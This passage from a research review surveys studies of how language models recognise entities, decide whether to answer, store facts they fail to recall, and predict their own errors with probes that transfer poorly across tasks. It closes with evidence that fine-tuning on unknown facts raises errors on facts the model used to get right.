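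Ferrando and colleagues also checked the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. This table shows how often each feature was active on those titles.

| Model | Unknown-name feature | Known-name feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

As expected, the unknown-name feature was active more often in all three models, but in the Gemma models it missed almost half of the titles. Some of these titles may also have appeared in older text.

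Unfamiliar names consist of less predictable tokens, so the features might simply track how predictable a token is. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on general web text and found almost no relationship, with correlations of at most 0.07.

### Switching the features on and off

Next, Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect refusals. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had fine-tuned to decline some questions it can't answer, 100 questions about unknown subjects. As the model processed each question, they added a feature's direction to its activations, scaled to about twice the size of the activations. This technique is called steering.

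Adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. For example, the unaltered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, but with this feature added it made up an answer. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's parameters so that it could no longer produce the unknown-name direction. The results were weaker in the other models, and in Llama 3.1 8B the known-name feature did not reduce refusals.

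The autoencoders were trained on the pre-trained model, yet steering with their features changed whether the chat model refused. This suggests that pre-training creates the recognition signal and that fine-tuning connects it to refusal. Adding the unknown-name feature also affected recall by weakening later layers' attention to the name, which they normally use to retrieve facts about it.

Steering at this strength pushes a feature far beyond the values it takes on ordinary text, so it can't show that the model normally uses the feature to decide whether to answer. Che and Li reproduced the strong effect, with refusals rising from 33% to 79%. They then changed the unknown-name feature only at the name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the extreme value that steering reaches raised refusals by 12 points.

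Copying the feature's value from questions about unknown subjects into matching questions about known ones reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in refusal rates, and that too could be chance. The two published features therefore track recognition but explain little of the model's ordinary refusals.

The model may spread information about whether it recognises a subject over many features. For Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li computed a single direction from the average difference in activations between known and unknown names. Copying the value along this direction from unknown to known subjects reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals between the two groups. The reverse swap should have stopped the model refusing questions about unknown subjects, but it removed only 7% of the difference. Other parts of the model may compensate when one copy of the information changes.

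### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) proposed a more detailed mechanism for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others on particular prompts.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to "can't answer" features that are active by default in any conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names make them more active.

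When the question is about Michael Jordan, features related to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". On this account, the model declines to answer unless it recognises the subject.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the account by changing the features in the real model. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the effects required changes much larger than the features' normal values. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also chose cases where the method worked, and it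 gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A recognition signal doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to answer. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested newer models on real and invented Polish people and cities. In the largest model from each of four families, a probe at the end of the question separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier that used only the spelling of the names reached at most 0.79. Yet three of these models, Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B, never declined in 1,600 answers each. They were wrong about most of the real subjects, many of which were obscure.

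The fourth model, Gemma-4-12B, did decline to answer, and Brzezinka could control this by steering its activations. Pushing them towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero. But recognition wasn't the only influence on its refusals, because without steering it declined more than half of the questions about real people and only 3% of those about real cities.

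Steering with a recognition signal can also have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used a probe on Gemma 2 2B to perfectly separate questions about 50 real subjects from questions about 50 invented ones. When they added the average difference between the two groups to the model's activations, the model fabricated more. The perfect separation is less impressive because many of the invented names, such as "Norlandia", look invented. Still, the result shows that a direction can reveal whether a model recognises a subject without reliably making it decline to answer.

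### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model can recognise a subject and still not know the fact the user wants. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it could not confidently name one.

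On the Karpathy question, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these recognition features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The likely explanation is that recognising Karpathy's name removed the default refusal even though the model could not recall a paper by him. The model then produced a plausible answer from its knowledge that he works on deep learning.

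This may also be why, in HalluHard, models tended to decline questions about invented works but gave false answers about obscure real ones. An obscure name may be familiar enough to suppress a refusal even when the model can't supply the details. Nobody has traced the mechanism in those models, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

When a model recognises a subject but gets a fact wrong, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact or stored it and failed to recall it.

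Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold knowledge that they don't express. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They then scored every answer separately with token probabilities, P(True) and a probe trained on other questions. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scored higher. If the probe beats every score based on the model's output probabilities, they call the difference "hidden knowledge".

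One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are Gemma 2 9B's scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
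| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model almost always answered "BMW" and never produced the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although it gave it a score below 0.5. A correct ranking shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model is confident in it.

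Across all questions, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. This share fell to 7.2% when the answer's token probability also had to be below 1%. SliCK labels a fact Unknown after only 170 failed attempts, so some "unknown" facts may be stored.

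This knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, but a real user would not have that answer.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied the same distinction in larger models without looking at their activations. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the answer appears, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's answers to either task were right.

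To test recall, they removed this context and asked four questions. For example, two might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and two might ask which band played its first gig at that club. A model had to answer all four correctly more than half of the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% when answering directly and 11–12% when they reasoned first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they had not stored.

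Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. It directly recalled 85% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63% of those from the unpopular ones. In small models, missing facts were the larger problem. Gemma 3 1B was missing 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27B version.

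These figures may overstate how much models store in general. Training data probably covers Wikipedia better than most sources, and the surrounding text may help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. The recall test is strict, because a model must answer in both directions to pass.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found further evidence that the two kinds of error differ. They steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards correct answers. This corrected up to 22% of errors on facts the models could produce under other prompts, but less than 8% of errors on facts they consistently got wrong.

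### Recognition and the chance of being right

A recognition signal indicates whether a subject is familiar, but a model's chance of answering correctly varies between questions about that subject. For example, a model may correctly name the sport an athlete plays but not the athlete's birthplace, even though the name is equally familiar in both questions. Recognition also does not show whether the model can recall a fact it has stored.

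Brzezinka found that a probe in Bielik-11B distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but predicted which questions about real subjects the model would get wrong with an AUROC of only 0.76. The probe's raw scores were also poorly calibrated as estimates of how likely the model was to be wrong.

Che and Li found a similar gap when they asked about the same subject under two names, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Gemma 2 2B was right 11 percentage points more often with the common name, which also activated the known-name feature more strongly. Copying the feature's higher value into the question with the rare name did not improve accuracy. Copying all the activations at that point recovered nearly the whole gain, so most of the information that helped the model answer was outside the feature.

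Ferrando and colleagues had to search separately for a feature that predicts errors. They compared activations after the whole question for right and wrong answers, leaving out refusals. The best feature they found in an earlier Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

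## Does a self-knowledge probe trained on one kind of question work on another?

Whether a model recognises a name is a weak guide to whether it can answer a question about that name. A probe trained on the model's right and wrong answers is a more direct guide, but in most tests it becomes much less accurate on a new kind of question, especially one that requires a different skill. This matters because researchers can mark the answers to only a limited set of questions, and users ask many others.

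### Training on trivia alone

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), their trained estimate of a model's chance of answering correctly, worked on new tasks. They used Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. For each training question from TriviaQA, the model wrote 30 answers at temperature 1. If 20 were right and 10 were wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", so the ideal prediction was about 67%.

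The researchers gave the model an extra output, called a value head, that converts the activations at the last token of the question into one number. They chose this over training the model to state a percentage in words. They trained the whole model along with the value head, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged.

On new TriviaQA questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues then tried it on other tasks, including LAMBADA, in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. For comparison, they trained another version on trivia, LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python programming together. Neither version trained on GSM8K. These are the results for the 52-billion-parameter model:

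| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

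After training on trivia alone, P(IK) still did better than chance on every task at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. On LAMBADA, however, its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. The model gave low probabilities to almost all the passages, including many it could complete correctly. Training on all four tasks largely fixed this.

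The probe trained on trivia had a higher AUROC on arithmetic than on trivia (0.928 against 0.864) but a worse Brier score (0.194 against 0.151). It ranked the arithmetic questions well, but its probabilities were too far from the real success rates. Recalibration could fix that, but it would help less on LAMBADA, where the ranking was also weak.

Most of the miscalibration on new tasks was underconfidence, so a system that declined whenever P(IK) was low would have refused many questions it could answer. On GSM8K, however, training on four tasks instead of one improved calibration overall but made the model overconfident.

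P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised P(IK) to 78%, although the training questions had no articles. On GSM8K, correct hints produced a higher P(IK) than incorrect ones, and hints copied from other problems lowered it.

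### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

A model trained this way might learn only which questions are hard for language models in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pre-training data. They trained each to predict its own accuracy on TriviaQA, then looked at the test questions that only one of them answered correctly (650 for model A and 826 for model B).

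| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher P(IK) values to the questions it could answer itself, but the difference was only about six percentage points. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have given higher values to the same group of questions, so P(IK) contains some information about the particular model.

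Kadavath and colleagues also trained two models, A and B, to predict each other's accuracy. A predicted B's accuracy with an AUROC of 0.846, while B predicted its own with 0.872. Both models predicted A's accuracy with an AUROC of 0.863. Much of what models learn from P(IK) training therefore seems to be about the questions rather than their own knowledge. Knowing which trivia questions are generally hard probably doesn't help much in judging a programming problem.

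### Testing probes across datasets

Later studies mostly trained small probes on unchanged models to judge answers the models had already written. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, including trivia, maths, common-sense reasoning and film reviews. They read the activations at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut's capital.

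The self-knowledge probe worked well when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, its AUROC was 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on maths. Probes that read only the end of the question, as P(IK) does, scored 0.76 and 0.72.

Orgad and colleagues then tried each probe on the other nine datasets. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, partly because the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. The transferred probes rarely beat a simple measure that uses the model's output scores for the answer tokens and needs no training. Earlier reports of transfer may therefore reflect information already available from the token probabilities.

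Some probes transferred between datasets that required the same skill. A probe trained on one set of factual questions often worked on another, and the same was true of common-sense reasoning questions.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with seven datasets and three other models. Probes trained on general factual questions worked on other sets of such questions, but probes trained on biology or maths questions did not transfer well to other datasets.

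A linear probe is a direction in the model's activations, so two probes can be compared by the angle between them. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another general factual set, were above 0.7. Pairs with more similar directions tended to transfer better. The probes clearly differed a great deal between tasks, but "orthogonal", meaning at right angles, is a strong word for this result, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees.

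A probe trained on six of the datasets did not work well on the seventh, and a non-linear probe did no better. A single probe trained on all seven worked almost as well as the specialised ones, so one probe can cover several tasks if its training data include them.

Poor transfer makes it hard to choose a safe cut-off. Azizian and colleagues wanted to approve no more than 30% of the wrong answers on a dataset the probes had not been trained on. With the default cut-off, the probes approved 34% on average, and far more on some datasets. A more cautious method reduced the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers approved from 52% to 24%.

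### Detecting the task instead of the error

A probe can also score well by detecting something other than errors, such as the type of task. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this problem in RAGTruth, a dataset of model replies based on supplied material. The replies cover question answering, summarising and writing descriptions from JSON, a structured data format. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its descriptions, but in about half of its other replies.

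Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that marks every JSON description as a hallucination and everything else as accurate. It had an AUROC of 0.71 without examining any replies, while ReDeEP, the leading detector at the time, scored 0.73 to 0.75. A probe on the model's activations could also identify JSON tasks perfectly, so other detectors could easily have learned the same shortcut.

Dubanowska and colleagues found that a simple linear probe scored 0.80 on RAGTruth but only 0.51 when they transferred it to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The best of the five methods they transferred scored 0.55. RAGTruth tests whether a reply is faithful to a supplied text, so these results don't directly measure how well a probe detects missing knowledge. But they show why a high score on one mixed dataset is weak evidence that a detector will work on other data.

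Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested detectors based on "hallucination neurons". Earlier researchers had found that wrong answers to trivia questions could be predicted from the activity of these neurons, which make up less than 0.1% of the individual units in a model's feed-forward layers. Vaddi and Vaddi trained detectors in six fields, using five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the field a detector was trained on and 0.563 in the others.

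| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

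The code detector barely worked even on code, so it had little to transfer. But even with code excluded, the average falls from 0.82 to 0.59 when detectors are transferred. In some models, the transferred detector did worse than chance. One trained on code in Nemotron-Mini-4B scored 0.21 on moral questions, meaning it mostly ranked wrong answers as safer than right ones. Some tests used as few as 26 questions, so the figures for single models are uncertain.

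### A new subject or a new task?

These experiments usually change the task as well as the subject. In Vaddi and Vaddi's study, the model judges whether financial news is positive or negative, whether an action is morally acceptable, and whether a program has a security flaw. Misjudging the tone of a news item is a different kind of error from failing to recall a fact.

Probes transferred best between law and science. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both fields involve structured logical reasoning. But the questions in both fields were also multiple-choice, so the shared format could explain some or all of the transfer.

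One way to separate the two changes is to keep the subject the same and vary the task. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, did this with facts about where cities are. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, starting with simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Harder statements used the same kind of fact but added a negation, joined two facts or required counting. One counting statement was that exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany.

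In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the simple statements worked on negated statements only from the middle layers onwards. In several early layers, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 because it ranked almost all the false ones above the true ones. Transfer also weakened as the statements required more steps to check. So a probe can fail on a new task even when the subject hasn't changed. This evidence is indirect, because the probes were tested on statements written by researchers rather than on the model's own answers.

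Tests that change only the subject are harder to find. Among the studies above, the biology questions used by Azizian and colleagues come closest, and probes transferred poorly to them. But these questions come from a specialist dataset and may also differ from general trivia in wording and answer format.

### Training on many datasets

The failures above could mean that models have no general internal signal of truth, or that probes trained on one dataset learn patterns specific to that dataset. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general signal may exist and that varied training data can help a probe find it. The hyperplane in the title is the flat boundary that a linear probe draws between right and wrong answers.

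A probe trained for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on new questions from that set but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Training probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task raised accuracy on the same eight datasets to about 70%. Those eight belonged to three kinds of task absent from training. The best result for Mistral 7B was 77%.

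Liu and colleagues found that probes generally became more accurate when trained on more kinds of task, but that ten training examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

This result is closer than it seems to the finding by Azizian and colleagues that mixed training did not solve the problem. Both groups found a substantial loss of accuracy on new tasks. In Liu and colleagues' study, a probe that also trained on examples from the test datasets reached 79%, compared with 69% for the same kind of probe without them. They disagree more about whether the remaining accuracy is good evidence of a general signal. Liu and colleagues also used many more training datasets, which may explain why they had more success.

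Another important difference is where the wrong answers came from. Liu and colleagues took them from the incorrect options in multiple-choice questions, altered correct text, or had GPT models write plausible falsehoods. Azizian and colleagues used the tested model's own mistakes, which are probably harder to detect because the model has already generated them as likely answers. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size separated right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them.

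A probe that detects falsehoods written by someone else may therefore do much worse on the model's own errors, which are the ones that matter to users. For example, it could flag a false claim about a famous city but miss the model's invented birthplace for an obscure botanist.

### Removing shortcuts from the training data

Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) reported in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* that probes trained on TriviaQA alone could work on two other factual datasets, HaluEval and PopQA. They used three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and labelled the models' own answers.

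Bhandari and colleagues try to stop a probe from relying on features such as length. If right answers in TriviaQA tend to be shorter than wrong ones, an ordinary probe can score well by detecting short answers, then fail on a dataset where length doesn't matter. They add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to predict whether that word is appropriate. Right and wrong answers appear equally often with each word, so neither the length of the answer nor the added word predicts the label by itself.

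This table compares the AUROC of these probes with that of probes trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels. All of them are small non-linear networks.

| Model | TriviaQA: new labels | TriviaQA: ordinary labels | HaluEval: new labels | HaluEval: ordinary labels | PopQA: new labels | PopQA: ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
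| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Probes trained on the new labels did better in five of the six transfer tests, even though ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA itself for Gemma and Llama. This is consistent with ordinary probes relying partly on shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. But the two kinds of probe also read the activations at different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

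The non-linear probes may still use shortcuts. For example, a probe could learn to rate "True" as correct after a short answer and "False" as correct after a long one. Answer length and the added word are informative only together, and a linear probe can't easily combine them, whereas a non-linear one can. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of their non-linear probes' advantage.

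PopQA is the more relevant test for unfamiliar questions because it asks about little-known subjects. Probes generally transferred less well to PopQA, and this transfer depended on more of the information in the activations. When Bhandari and colleagues reduced Gemma's activations from 2,304 dimensions to the 64 that varied most on TriviaQA, the probe kept 95% of its above-chance performance on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA.

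Some of the poor results on PopQA may come from the labels. The models often asked for clarification about ambiguous names, and the automatic scoring marked these replies as wrong.

These results are consistent with the failures found by Orgad and Azizian, because all three datasets consist of factual questions and both earlier studies found that probes could transfer between such datasets. Bhandari and colleagues mainly compared their probes with other probes, so it is unclear how much information the probes add to the token probabilities.

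### Accuracy on nearby questions, consistency elsewhere

A probe that works on a new subject may still not measure what its trainers intended. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy. On questions unlike the training data, the predictions followed output consistency more closely than accuracy.

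They used multiple-choice questions on medicine, arithmetic and a range of academic subjects. This let them calculate both quantities directly from the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

Output consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M

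Here *M* is the number of options and *H* = −Σ *p* log *p* is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

Suppose a model answers three medical questions with four options each:

| Question | Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
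|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly right | 94% | 2%, 2%, 2% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Firmly wrong | 2% | 94%, 2%, 2% | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Unsure | 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

The model picks the same wrong option almost every time on the second question. Its answers are as consistent as on the first question, so a prediction based on consistency alone can't distinguish the two questions.

Such predictions can still score well on average. Suppose a test has 60 questions that the model consistently gets right, 10 that it consistently gets wrong and 30 on which it is unsure. Its average accuracy is 81% on the first 70 questions and 25% on the other 30. A predictor that assigns each question the average for its group is perfectly calibrated, and its correlation with accuracy is 0.69, even though it assigns 81% to each of the 10 questions that the model almost always gets wrong.

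On a less familiar subject, the model might answer 20 questions consistently right and 50 consistently wrong, and be unsure about 30. The same predictor would still estimate 81% accuracy on the 70 questions with consistent answers, but the model's actual accuracy on them would be only 28%. These invented figures illustrate how a predictor that seems reliable in testing can become badly overconfident when consistent errors are more common.

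Yax and colleagues added a linear probe and a small set of trainable parameters to each model. They held out whole subjects for testing, such as ophthalmology, physiology and skin conditions within medicine. The test questions therefore covered new subjects in the same format as the training questions.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the held-out subjects (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.73. Some of the difference may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence, but the trained predictions clearly transferred to new subjects.

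The results for Qwen3.5-9B showed why this average was misleading. On the held-out medical questions, its predictions correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were good on questions the model usually answered correctly, but far too high on many that it consistently got wrong. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's real accuracy was often lower.

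On arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out category was multiplication by a one-digit number, which closely resembled the other arithmetic problems in the training data. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on medical or academic questions, the predictions followed consistency instead.

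To measure the effect of distance more directly, another model estimated how similar each test question was to the training questions. Predictions were closer to real accuracy on similar questions and closer to consistency on dissimilar ones. The correlation between distance and this shift was 0.49, so similarity explains some of the variation between questions but leaves much of it unexplained.

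The models learned in a similar order on most of the datasets. Their predictions began to follow consistency early in training. Later, on the medical and academic questions, the predictions matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the held-out ones. The models seem to have learned how well they did on particular questions and very similar ones, which an outside observer could also learn. This fits the finding by Kadavath and colleagues that one model could predict another's accuracy almost as well as its own.

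Output consistency is easy to calculate from a model's final output, so the probes might have been using information available only there. Yax and colleagues tested this by moving the probe to the middle of the network. Its predictions still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect an error it makes consistently, because it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Some of Orgad and colleagues' results support this. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to identify different patterns in those answers. The probes identified questions that produced many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but identified questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time with AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.67.

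But probes can detect some consistent errors from the model's activations. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose substantially on questions where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues likewise found that a probe could rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" even though the model almost always answered "BMW". These probes compared specific answers, whereas Yax and colleagues' probes predicted accuracy from the question and its options before the model chose one. The first two studies also tested their probes on questions similar to the training questions, so it remains unclear whether a probe could catch such errors on an unfamiliar subject.

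## Does fine-tuning on new facts make a model wrong about old ones?

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. In the best-known experiment, these errors appeared mainly after long training, once the model had memorised the new facts. Later studies found them after as little as one pass through the training data.

### The conjecture that fine-tuning teaches guessing

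Gao (2021) described the idea before the experiments, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, using the example of a model that learns by imitating people who know more than it does. When these people confidently state a fact the model lacks, it can imitate them only by guessing the missing information and acting as if it were certain.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument widely known in a 2023 talk. In one of his examples, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, the fine-tuning data contain a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model learned the title in pre-training, this trains it to state facts it has learned, but otherwise it trains the model to answer without having learned the fact, even though the answer is true.

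Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that a model fine-tuned on a fact it doesn't know might memorise the fact, which does no harm, or might generalise from the example and learn to make up answers to other questions. The people who write the examples can't prevent this, because they don't know which facts the model has already learned. Goldberg concluded that models need reinforcement learning, which gives made-up answers low scores.

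Some readers of Goldberg's post were unconvinced. One argued that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters could store the new fact properly, as pre-training does. Another pointed to results from OpenAI's InstructGPT, in which models hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning. But those results compared whole training methods, so they couldn't isolate the effect of unknown facts.

The conjecture is mainly that fine-tuning on new facts makes a model guess more on questions it could never answer. Most of the experiments instead measured factual forgetting, meaning new errors on questions the model used to get right. The two could be related, since a model that learns to answer without drawing on stored facts might do so even when it has the fact.

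### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect on PaLM 2-S, using their SliCK categories to separate known facts from unknown ones. Their EntityQuestions data covered 12 relations, such as where a place is, whom a person married and which label represents a musician. Every training set had 6,142 examples and the same mix of relations, but the share of Unknown facts varied from none to all. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and test questions.

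The researchers used real facts because invented ones could behave differently. Teaching a model that Barack Obama was born in London would contradict a fact that was probably in its training data, rather than add a missing one. Facts about invented people would avoid this contradiction, but in practice most new facts concern subjects that are already in the training data.

The researchers updated all the model's parameters for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. By then the model answered every training question correctly, a point they call convergence. They also recorded its performance at early stopping, the epoch when it did best on a separate set of development questions. Early stopping usually came after 5 to 10 epochs.

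The experiment used accuracy on 10,481 test questions as a stand-in for hallucination. About a third were Unknown, and the model got almost all of those wrong however it was trained, so differences in accuracy come mostly from questions it could answer before fine-tuning. The experiment did not measure the model's confidence in its answers.

Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and it fell further with longer training. The largest drop was about 14 percentage points. But a training set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, so the model might have done worse only because it had fewer useful examples. To check, Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown facts from each training set and trained on what was left.

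At early stopping, including unknown facts in the training data made almost no difference to accuracy. A model trained on 3,071 known and 3,071 unknown facts did about as well as one trained on the known facts alone. At convergence, the unknown facts lowered accuracy considerably, and removing them helped more when they made up a larger share of the data. Models trained only on known facts lost very little accuracy between early stopping and convergence, so longer training was not harmful in itself.

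This is because the model learned the unknown facts more slowly. At the early stopping point, it answered most of the known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. A known fact needs little adjustment because the model already assigns the right answer some probability. An unknown fact probably requires a new association between a particular subject and answer, which other training examples do little to reinforce.

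### Estimating the cost of an unknown fact

Gekhman and colleagues fitted an equation to the results from every epoch and training set. It counts a training example as "fitted" once the model answers it correctly:

Test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (fitted known examples ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (fitted unknown examples ÷ all examples)

The equation accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). For a training set that is half unknown, with every example fitted, it predicts:

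36.9 + (7.3 × 0.5) − (8.3 × 0.5) = 36.4%

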